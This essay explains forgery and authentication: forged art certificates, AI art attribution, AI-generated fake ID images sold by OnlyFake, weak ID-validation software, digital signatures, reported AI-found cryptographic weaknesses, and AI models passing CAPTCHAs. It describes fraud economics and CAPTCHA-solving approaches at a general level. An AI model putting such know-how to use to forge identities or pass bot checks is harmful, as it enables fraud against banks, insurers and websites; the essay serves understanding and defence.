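A loss adjuster, who investigates claims for insurers, received dozens of convincing certificates for a single collection of paintings. Accounts differ on what showed they were forged. Wilkins mentions clues in the files' metadata, the hidden information about how and when someone created them. According to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, certificates for different paintings carried identical descriptions. A more careful claimant could have avoided either mistake in a few minutes. Grace Best-Devereux, an adjuster at the claims firm Sedgwick, told the Financial Times that it might soon be impossible to spot forged documents from text that looks wrong.

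Insurance adjusters lost some of their better evidence when claimants stopped sending paper. In the Insurance Times article *Fakes are becoming more sophisticated and easier to come by*, an investigator at the adjusting firm McLarens says the firm used to test inks, consult handwriting experts and look for the faint dents that writing leaves on the sheet beneath. It now relies on metadata and on software that detects digital editing. Metadata is easier to fake than old ink, since rewriting it takes only the right program and no chemistry.

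Unlike Drewe's papers, an AI-written certificate has no matching record at the gallery that supposedly issued it. An insurer who calls the gallery will find this out however good the certificate looks, provided the gallery still exists and kept its files.

### Software and the van Eyck dispute

Software can also assess style. In February 2026, the Swiss company Art Recognition announced that two paintings long credited to the Flemish painter Jan van Eyck were probably not by him. Both show Saint Francis receiving the stigmata and date from about 1428 to 1432. Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck’s authorship* reports that the company's model gave negative results of 91 per cent for the Philadelphia version and 86 per cent for the Turin version.

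The company trains a separate model for each artist. Holland explains in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* that the model learns from two sets of photographs. One set shows paintings scholars accept as the artist's, and the other shows similar works by pupils, followers and forgers, as well as AI-generated imitations. The software cuts each image into small squares so the model learns brushwork as well as composition. Carina Popovici, who runs the company, says nobody knows for certain which patterns the models use.

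Maximiliaan Martens, a van Eyck scholar at Ghent University, rejected the finding. Only about 25 paintings by van Eyck survive, which Martens considers too few to train a model. Van Eyck's brushstrokes are also barely visible under a microscope, so they provide little data for a method based on brushwork. Restorers have repaired both pictures repeatedly, and some of the paint the model analyzed may be theirs. The Philadelphia version is on parchment glued to wood, an unusual surface for van Eyck. Martens also objected that the company had not published its method in a peer-reviewed journal.

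Another specialist, Till-Holger Borchert, was less troubled. He thought the results fitted the view, already held by some scholars, that van Eyck's workshop had produced both versions. But the percentages are hard to interpret for workshop paintings, because a model that chooses between "van Eyck" and "not van Eyck" cannot properly classify a picture that van Eyck designed and an assistant mostly painted.

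The objections about sample size and restoration seem strong enough that the two scores should change few minds, but they are weaker against this kind of software in general. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias-Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built with guidance from an expert curator, that shows which areas of a painting influenced its verdict. It was right 95.8 per cent of the time when highly confident. Pace (2026), in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*, reports that the test used 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by others. Answering "not Rembrandt" every time would have been right for 77 per cent of them, so the model had learned something. But experts supplied the attributions that counted as correct, and the model cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

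Few, if any, of the artists who made those 1,014 other paintings were trying to deceive a computer. A forger with access to such a model could photograph a draft, read the score, repaint the weak areas and try again. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, as secrecy did for the phone-based scores in Kenya, but it also prevents scholars from checking the results. Art Recognition has already faced this choice. Researchers at the University of Bradford, using facial recognition, had declared a disputed Madonna "undoubtedly" Raphael's, but in 2023 Art Recognition's model gave an 85 per cent chance that it was not. To make its result more credible, the company then published its Raphael dataset, which anyone can now use to train a similar model and practise against it.

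### Photographs of identity papers

The effort needed to forge identity papers has fallen much further. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often let new customers prove who they are by sending a photograph of a passport or driving licence. Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian forger, used to edit such images by hand. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that one good image could take up to a week. He then built OnlyFake, a website that filled in templates automatically and later used generative AI. It sold images for $15 each, including some that looked like photographs of a document lying on a sofa or a desk.

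The website OnlyFake produced at least 10,000 images of fake identity documents between about 2021 and 2024, some in packs of up to 1,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2026) in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. The site offered licences from all fifty American states and passports from about 56 other countries.

OnlyFake made it easier to fake a photograph of a passport, but not the passport itself. A passport has raised ink, holograms and special paper, and a photograph shows only what they look like from one angle. Banks that accepted photographs had therefore given up most of the protection that the physical document offered.

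Software that inspects these images often performs poorly. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on genuine licences from Maryland and California and on fakes made in its own laboratory. Five accepted more fakes than the department's threshold allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97 per cent of the genuine licences but accepted over 10 per cent of the fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a real licence. The vendor Microblink says its system accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents.

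If a system accepts a share *a* of fakes, someone who can keep trying needs 1 ÷ *a* fakes on average to get one accepted. The table compares the cost before and after OnlyFake.

| Share of fakes accepted | Fakes needed on average | Work at one week each | Cost at $15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 7 | 7 weeks | $109 |
| 5.7% | 18 | 4 months | $263 |
| 0.88% | 114 | More than 2 years | $1,705 |

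The figures depend on the assumptions that OnlyFake's images would pass as often as the department's fakes and that nobody blocks a customer after repeated failures. Even so, they suggest that the best system in the test would have stopped a forger working by hand, but not someone who bought cheap images and expected to launder a large sum.

One response is to ask for evidence that a still image can't provide. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), written for insurers facing the same problem with photographs of damaged cars, suggests asking for original documents by post, sending inspectors, or holding a live video call in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. These checks take up honest customers' time too, and video is likely to become easier to fake.

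A better response is to stop relying on appearance. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's identity standard published by NIST, separates two questions: whether a document is genuine, and whether the information on it is accurate. The checker can answer the second by asking an authoritative source, which NIST defines as one with access to the issuer's information or verified copies of it. If Maryland never issued a licence with that name and number, this check can expose the forgery however convincing it looks.

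Checking records doesn't stop a forger who puts a real person's stolen details on a fake licence. The standard therefore also requires evidence that the applicant is the person described, and NIST requires a check that this person is not dead. Records are only as reliable as the people who can alter them, as Drewe showed at the National Art Library. Passports with chips carry the issuer's digital signature, which reduces the need to consult records.

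The art market has few equivalents of a licensing office. Artists' foundations, which were best placed to catch forgeries, used to authenticate works by some modern painters, but their opinions could cost an owner millions. Sula reports that the Andy Warhol Foundation spent $7 million defending a lawsuit over its authentication decisions, after which several foundations stopped giving opinions.

### How many forgeries there are

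In 2014, the Fine Art Expert Institute, a Geneva laboratory, estimated that up to half of the art on the market was forged or misattributed. Stein notes that critics consider this estimate too high. The laboratory found that 70 to 90 per cent of the works it examined were not by the artist named. But owners mostly pay for such tests when they have doubts, and many wrong attributions are honest mistakes.

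Counting exposed forgeries has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the successful ones. Fifty known forgeries of an artist could mean about 56 in total if investigators catch 90 per cent, or 500 if they catch 10 per cent. Even for OnlyFake, where police had the operator and the website, the total is uncertain. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. Unless many customers paid much more than $15 an image, that would be 80,000 images, eight times the prosecutors' minimum.

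Tests on known forgeries show that a new method can catch the kinds of forgery people have already detected, but not that it can catch other kinds. Popovici ran Art Recognition's models on paintings by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger whose work had fooled experts and auction houses, and reports that the models classified every one as fake. But the company knew the answer in advance, and its training data can include known forgeries. Hendriks and colleagues likewise chose a painting whose forger had confessed.

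The Homeland Security test could measure how many fakes each system missed because the testers had supplied the fakes. Art historians have no comparable test. Confessions come closest, since a forger may reveal works that had passed every check. Van Meegeren's confession exposed paintings that leading experts had accepted, but he confessed only to avoid a trial for treason.

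## Digital signatures and the hardness of mathematics

The chip in a modern passport carries a digital signature from the country that issued it. A border officer's machine can check the signature with a little arithmetic, so nobody has to judge whether it looks right, as they would with a painting or a certificate. The method of signing is public, and a forger lacks only a secret number. The difficulty of forging a signature therefore depends on how hard it is to find that number or to produce a valid signature without it.

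### Keys, signing and checking

A signer generates a key pair, then uses the private key to make signatures and keeps it secret. Anyone can have a copy of the public key and use it to check those signatures. Computing the public key from the private key is quick, but computing the private key from the public key means solving a problem that appears to be computationally hard.

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, shows how this works with small numbers. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with an exponent, 3. The private key is another exponent, 7, which the signer can work out because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To sign the number 2, the signer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

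2⁷ = 128 = 3 × 33 + 29

The signature is 29. To check it, anyone can raise 29 to the 3rd power and divide by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the message.

If an RSA key used 33 as its product, a forger could factor it into 3 and 11 and work out the private key just as the signer did. Real RSA keys use a product more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one.

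### What counts as a forgery

The small version also has a weakness unrelated to factoring. The signature on 3 is 9. Multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives 29 × 9 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33, and 30 is a valid signature on 6. Someone who has seen two signed messages can therefore sign a third without the key. Real schemes prevent this by first passing the message through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, random-looking number.

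In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Rivest defined unforgeability in a way that rules out such tricks. They imagined a game in which the forger has the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer did not sign, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if every forger with a feasible amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

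The definition deliberately allows the forger to study genuine signatures. An art forger learns from studying genuine works, but even a million genuine signatures should not help a forger produce another.

### The cost gap

Many signature schemes aim to make the best known attack take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10¹³ years, several hundred times the age of the universe. An ordinary laptop can produce a genuine signature in a few milliseconds or less.

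| Steps the attack needs | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 10¹³ years |
| 2¹¹² | 160 million years |
| 2⁹⁶ | 2,500 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |

Buying more machines hardly helps the forger, since a million of them would still need ten million years. A shortcut that halved the exponent would reduce the time to 18 seconds on a single machine. One such shortcut is already known. Many signatures rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, for which the private key is one of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, but a method from the 1970s finds it in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Designers chose 256 bits to allow for this.

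The figure of 10¹³ years assumes that no better shortcut exists, and nobody has proved this for any signature scheme in use. In 1977, Rivest estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but a team using the computers of about 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, mainly because algorithms had improved.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can efficiently check a proposed solution. Whether the two classes are the same is the best-known open question in computer science. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson endorses an informal version of the question, which is whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best method.

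Anyone can check whether a guessed private key matches a public key, so finding the key is an NP problem. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm would find the key, and no signature that the public can check would meet the formal definition of security.

A proof that P and NP differ would show that every efficient algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare. It would not show that any signature is secure, because signers choose their keys at random, so forging has to be hard for almost every key. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can find a factor of those at once, so RSA relies on signers multiplying two large primes.

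Signers must also be able to create a hard problem whose answer they already know. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Pessiland, where many problems are hard on average but nobody can create hard problems together with their answers. P and NP differ in Pessiland, yet it has no secure signatures. The theoretical conditions also concern only how running times grow as keys get longer, so a scheme could satisfy all of them and still have an attack that is fast for keys of the size people use.

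Lattice cryptography partly closes the gap between hard cases and typical ones. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a common hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given position when the description of the grid is unhelpful. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that a method for solving random instances of certain lattice problems would also solve the hardest instances of related ones. It is still a conjecture that those hardest instances are hard.

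### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures about hardness. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

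OpenAI's algorithm does better, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time is roughly 2 raised to a multiple of

*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

The factor after *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a separate refutation discovered by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

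The factor shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it falls to a half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the details of OpenAI's algorithm that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that.

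The refutation does not show that P equals NP, and Fortnow points out that it does not extend to NP problems in general. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no advantage. Most signature schemes never relied on the hypothesis. However, researchers soon used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on lattices with a special algebraic structure, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers.

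The refutation is also evidence about how far to trust expert opinion on hardness. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed a stronger form of the hypothesis among several assumptions that were uncertain but unlikely to be disproved soon. Both forms were refuted ten years later. OpenAI proved another assumption on his list, the unique games conjecture, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports.

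### The lattice results

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography using an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Two of the main ones, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys, use structured lattices, which allow smaller keys and faster computation than unstructured ones.

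On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in about *n* raised to a multiple of log *n* steps, where *n* measures the size of each structured component. The number of steps grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But CIRG estimates that using the algorithm to attack the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than older attacks need.

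Both standards use *n* = 256, so with a multiple of 1 the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. The attack actually takes far more computation because the formula leaves out constants, which later work may reduce. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether the attack will then need less computation than existing ones at the sizes people use. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change of keys could introduce mistakes.

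On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The more serious discoveries of that week are still secret. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

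Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule.

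Nobody has officially named the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to infer them from guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and for a family of signatures that includes the popular Ed25519, but accepts RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer.

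The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. It also notes that cryptographers call a scheme "broken" once any attack beats its claimed security. An attack that took 2⁹⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would break the curve in this sense, but the machine described above would still need 2,500 years for each key.

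If a practical attack exists, nobody can detect the forgeries by inspecting them. A forger who has worked out the private key can produce the same signatures as its owner, so the issuer gets no early warning from a rise in crude fakes. The forger could also sign a contract today and date it 2019. A genuine contract from 2019 would then need other evidence of its age, such as a copy that a third party had held since then.

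As with banknotes, replacing a signature scheme protects people only once they stop accepting the old one. According to Valsorda, systems that check identities stay vulnerable as long as they trust even one weak key.

### Fallbacks

Hash-based signatures use hash functions instead of lattices or elliptic curves. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer prepares to sign a single bit by picking two secret random numbers and publishing the hash of each. The signer later reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. A forger who wants to change the bit has to find a number that produces the other published hash.

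A full signature uses 256 such pairs, one for each bit of the message's hash. Each set of pairs is safe for only one message, because signing a second message would reveal more of the numbers and let a forger combine them. NIST's standard, SLH-DSA, combines a vast number of these limited-use keys under one short public key, which makes the signatures longer.

In 1990 John Rompel proved that secure signatures exist if there is any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Every signature scheme needs such a function, so hash-based schemes can in principle rest on the weakest assumption available, but any actual scheme depends on a particular hash function, which may have flaws.

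Another fallback is to sign each message with two schemes and accept it only if both signatures are valid. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If each scheme had a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. But an AI system able to break one may well be able to break the other, in which case the chance of both failing could be as high as 5 per cent.

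Authentication codes can do without hardness altogether. Suppose two people share a pair of secret numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 100. The sender attaches a tag to the message *m*, which is also a number:

tag = remainder of (*a* × *m* + *b*) ÷ 101

With *a* = 37 and *b* = 54, the tag for message 12 is 94. An eavesdropper who sees the message and its tag can't work out *a*, because every value of *a* is consistent with some value of *b*. The tag for message 13 is 94 + *a*, less 101 if necessary, so all 101 possible values are equally likely. Unlimited computing power does not improve the eavesdropper's odds of forging it. Replacing 101 with a prime near 2¹²⁸ reduces the chance of a correct guess to about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

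This security requires the two people to exchange the secret safely beforehand and to use a fresh *b* for every message, since two tags made with the same numbers would reveal both numbers. The recipient can also compute tags, so a judge shown a tagged message could not tell which of the two had written it. An authentication code therefore suits messages between a bank and its branch better than it suits a public record.

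| Method | Bytes added to a message | What a forger must overcome | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | A problem on a 256-bit curve | Yes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 | A structured-lattice problem | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, shortest signatures | 7,856 | A hash function | Yes |
| Those versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA combined | 10,276 | Both | Yes |
| Authentication code | 16 | Pure chance | No |

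### Proof of work

Hash functions can also prove that someone has spent money. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring e-mail senders to do a small computation for each message. In later versions, the sender searches for a number that, when hashed with the message, gives a result starting with, say, 20 binary zeros. Finding the number takes about a million attempts on average, while the recipient can check it by computing one hash. Computer scientists call this proof of work.

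If the computation costs a tenth of a cent, someone who sends 40 e-mails a day pays 4 cents, and a spammer who sends a million pays $1,000. Honest and dishonest people pay the same for each message, so the price cannot separate them the way education does in Spence's model. It deters spammers only because they send far more messages and gain far less from each. Spammers who have taken over other people's computers avoid the cost.

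Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide which record of payments is correct. Miners compete to solve computational puzzles, and each winner adds a block of payments and collects a reward. Someone with more computing power than all the other miners combined could buy something, then replace the recent blocks with versions that omit the payment.

The economist Eric Budish asked in 2018 what it costs to deter this. Anyone can become a miner, so miners' spending on each block rises until it roughly equals the reward *R*, much as free entry removes forgers' profits in the banknote model. An attacker has to outspend them for a while, at a net cost of some multiple *a* of that amount. If a successful attack is worth *V*, deterring it requires

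*R* > *V* ÷ *a*

Suppose an attack on Bitcoin would bring in $1 billion and cost as much as ten block rewards. To make the attack unprofitable, each reward must exceed $100 million. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the system would have to pay miners more than $14 billion a day for as long as the attack remained possible. The required payment would double if the value at stake doubled. With signatures, by contrast, a slightly longer key can double the forger's work while adding almost nothing to the signer's.

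Budish acknowledges that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are good for little else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would also destroy the value of the attacker's equipment. That raises the cost of an attack considerably, but it protects the system only if attacks cause a collapse.

### A barrier or a conjecture

A good signature is much harder to forge than to produce honestly, by a far wider margin than any other evidence described so far. Checking it takes no skill, and better printing or more fluent writing does not help a forger. The new standards have also withstood some capable attackers. Valsorda argues that the lattice result should increase confidence in ML-DSA and ML-KEM, because it suggests that AI companies have been attacking them and have found nothing better.

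But the case for hardness is mostly that people have looked for fast methods and failed to find them. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why experts believed two other conjectures, about the fastest way to solve certain problems on lists and networks. His reasons were that many people had tried to find faster methods and that he thought none existed. By the time he published the notes, new results from OpenAI and Anthropic had made them out of date. People's failure to find a faster method is therefore weak evidence that a better searcher would fail too.

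AI can also prove that problems are hard. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But no known result, including this one, proves that a signature scheme is secure, so the most capable AI systems have so far been better placed to overturn the assumptions behind signatures than to prove them.

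Someone who finds a shortcut may also keep it secret. In 2012, researchers discovered that Flame, a program used for spying in the Middle East, carried a forged certificate that made it look like Microsoft software. Its makers had forged the certificate using an unpublished variant of the known attack on MD5, an old and weak hash function. The public learned of the variant only because someone found the program.

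Mathematical hardness still seems the best available barrier against a capable forger, provided people recognize that it may not last. Trust in a scheme should depend on how hard people have tried to break it with the strongest available AI systems, and outsiders can judge that only if someone publishes the failed attempts. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which schemes they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each.

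Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported that the agency had already stopped the companies' work and wanted a first look at future findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Restrictions might delay the next attack, but they would leave the public unable to tell whether a scheme had resisted the best models or nobody had been allowed to test it.

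### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a perfect signature scheme shows only that someone used the private key. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without breaking any cryptography. They had altered the web page that staff used to approve transfers so that it showed a routine transaction, while the staff's devices validly signed a different one that gave the thieves control of the funds.

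Deceiving or threatening a key's owner into signing a message is not forgery under the formal definition. In the game that defines unforgeability, the attacker can have any message signed on request and wins only by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The definition also doesn't cover an assistant who uses the key while its owner is away, or software that the owner has given the key to and that approves requests automatically. Nor does a signature show that two keys belong to different people, which is the problem personhood credentials try to solve.

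If forging an executive's signature would take 10¹³ years but persuading the executive to sign without reading takes one phone call, then faking the executive's approval takes only the phone call. Better mathematics does not make that any harder. This limits what signed approvals can show about human control, since a person who signs whatever a system presents produces the same signatures as one who reads each request and could have refused.

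## Proving that an account belongs to a person

Digital signatures don't limit how many people someone can pretend to be. Anyone with a laptop can generate thousands of key pairs and sign a petition once with each, and every signature will be valid. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person creates many identities in a system that treats each as a separate participant. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have sixteen personalities.

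Inventing people helps an attacker wherever an institution counts responses. Invented neighbours could shift even the median budget of the shared garden. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US communications regulator in 2017, when it asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. Sellers also use invented bidders to push up prices, and banned users return to websites under new names.

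An honest participant needs only one identity, while an attacker needs many. The ideal evidence would therefore be very easy to provide for a person's first account and very hard to provide for the second.

### Puzzles that only people could solve

Websites first relied on CAPTCHAs, short puzzles that computer scientists developed in the early 2000s. The puzzles used tasks, such as reading distorted letters, that were supposed to be easy for nearly everyone but too hard for a program. In Google's version, reCAPTCHA, visitors pick out the squares of a picture that contain, say, buses or traffic lights. Even a perfect puzzle would have shown only that a person was present, and that person could still have solved a hundred puzzles for a hundred accounts.

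The premise failed gradually. By 2016, software could solve about 70 per cent of Google's picture puzzles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported solving all of them with image-recognition software partly trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Their bots needed about as many puzzles to get through as people did.

Attackers no longer need to train a model specifically to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free, general-purpose image models on an ordinary laptop to pass 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. Half of the successful sessions took less than a minute. The models got only 58 per cent of one type of puzzle exactly right and 43.5 per cent of the other, but reCAPTCHA allows some mistakes and offers another puzzle after a wrong answer.

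Other designs hold up better against general-purpose AI agents. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle, including sliding pieces into place and restoring scrambled pictures. The best model solved 90 per cent, and the others solved between 9 and 74 per cent. Scores fell when the benchmark also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with the answer. Developers have released stronger models since then, and an attacker needs only one program that works.

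Many sites now judge visitors by their behaviour instead. The latest reCAPTCHA gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, based on signals such as the browser, its cookies and its history. Like the phone-based credit scores in Kenya, this score relies on behaviour that people can imitate. A bot can add small irregularities to its mouse movements or use a Google account with a long history. When the score is too low, the site often shows a picture puzzle, which free software can solve.

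Adler and colleagues report that companies defend their use of CAPTCHAs by saying they aim to make attacks unprofitable, not impossible. The same reasoning underlies requiring e-mail senders to do a little computation. But workers have long solved puzzles for fractions of a cent each, so CAPTCHAs only ever deterred abuse of very low value. Free software that solves the puzzles removes most of that deterrent. Harder puzzles would not restore it without driving away more genuine visitors, some of whom already give up.

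### Enrolling each person once

An institution can check each person once and issue a credential that many websites accept, so visitors don't have to be tested repeatedly. Adler and colleagues call this a personhood credential. The issuer gives each person at most one, and holders can use it without revealing who they are. The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 make the assumption about cryptography less safe than it looked in 2024.

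An issuer still has to determine whether an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. One way is to have the applicant present a passport or tax number, which the issuer checks against the passport's chip or official records and marks as used. The issuer does not have to record which credential it gave in return. Getting a second credential requires another genuine document or somebody else's stolen details, which is expensive for most people, although a government that prints passports can create extra identities at almost no cost.

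The best-known biometric system for proving personhood is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin, whose co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI. The personhood proposal, several of whose authors worked at OpenAI, discloses this connection and says it does not endorse World ID. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* explains that to enrol, a person installs an app and visits an Orb, a device about the size of a football that scans their irises and checks that they are human. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets a World ID. *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return* (Weiss, 2025) reports that they also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency.

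A forger can pay someone else to be scanned, which is much easier than building an artificial eye or tampering with an Orb. The comparison with earlier scans can also reject honest people. If the software wrongly matched two people once in a billion comparisons, and 10 million people had enrolled, about one in a hundred new applicants would appear to have enrolled already.

Vouching networks need no documents or scanners. They start with a group of trusted members, and a newcomer joins when enough members vouch for them. Some networks make members stake money on their judgement. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that vouching is weak here because friends can observe someone's skill as an electrician but not the absence of a second identity. Someone known in two separate social circles could enrol in each, and a few colluding friends could admit invented members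 who then vouch for more. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such networks, describes a trade-off between limiting people to one identity, protecting their privacy and doing without a central authority.

In-person events, sometimes called pseudonym parties, rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several venues at the same time. The organisers close the doors and give each person one credential on the way out, without asking for names. A false identity then costs as much as hiring somebody for the afternoon. Corrupt organisers could hand out extra credentials, though attendees can check the number by counting the people in the room. Honest participants also have to give up an afternoon, and people who are ill, at work or far away cannot get a credential.

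### Using a credential without giving a name

Whichever check the issuer uses, the credential can be a key pair. The applicant's phone creates the pair and keeps the private key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. To open an account, the holder has to show that they have the private key for some entry on the list without revealing which one. They can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

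A version with small numbers shows how this is possible. Let a public key be the remainder when 5ˣ is divided by 23, where *x* is the private key. Ana's private key is 6, so her public key is 8. She can disguise it by choosing a random number, say 3, and multiplying by 5³:

8 × 5³ = 1,000 = 43 × 23 + 11

The disguised key is 11, and its private key is 6 + 3 = 9. Someone who sees only the 11 cannot tell which key on the list it came from, because any of them could have become 11 with a different random number.

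To prove that she is on the list, Ana disguises every key on it, each with its own random number, shuffles the results and sends them to the website. The website then makes one of two demands, chosen at random:

- Ana must reveal all the random numbers and the shuffling, which shows that the disguised list came from the real one.
- Ana must reveal the private key of one disguised entry, which shows that she can use a key on the disguised list.

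An impostor could prepare for the first demand by disguising the real list, or for the second by slipping in a key of their own, but not for both, so they have a 50% chance of being caught each round. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh disguise, their chance of success is below one in a million. The website never learns which key is Ana's, because she never meets both demands for the same disguised list. Real systems use very large numbers and much shorter proofs.

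So far, nothing stops Ana from opening a hundred accounts with the same key. She must also send a nullifier, a number that her phone computes from her private key and the website's name, along with a proof that the number is correct. Her nullifier for a given website never changes, so the site can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Her nullifiers for different websites look unrelated, so companies cannot use them to connect her accounts, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

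The nullifier limits each key to one account per site, and the enrolment check limits each person to one key per issuer. Credentials also expire, so stolen ones eventually stop working. If a site accepts three issuers, someone can enrol with all three and open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over who counts as a person.

### The price of 10,000 false voices

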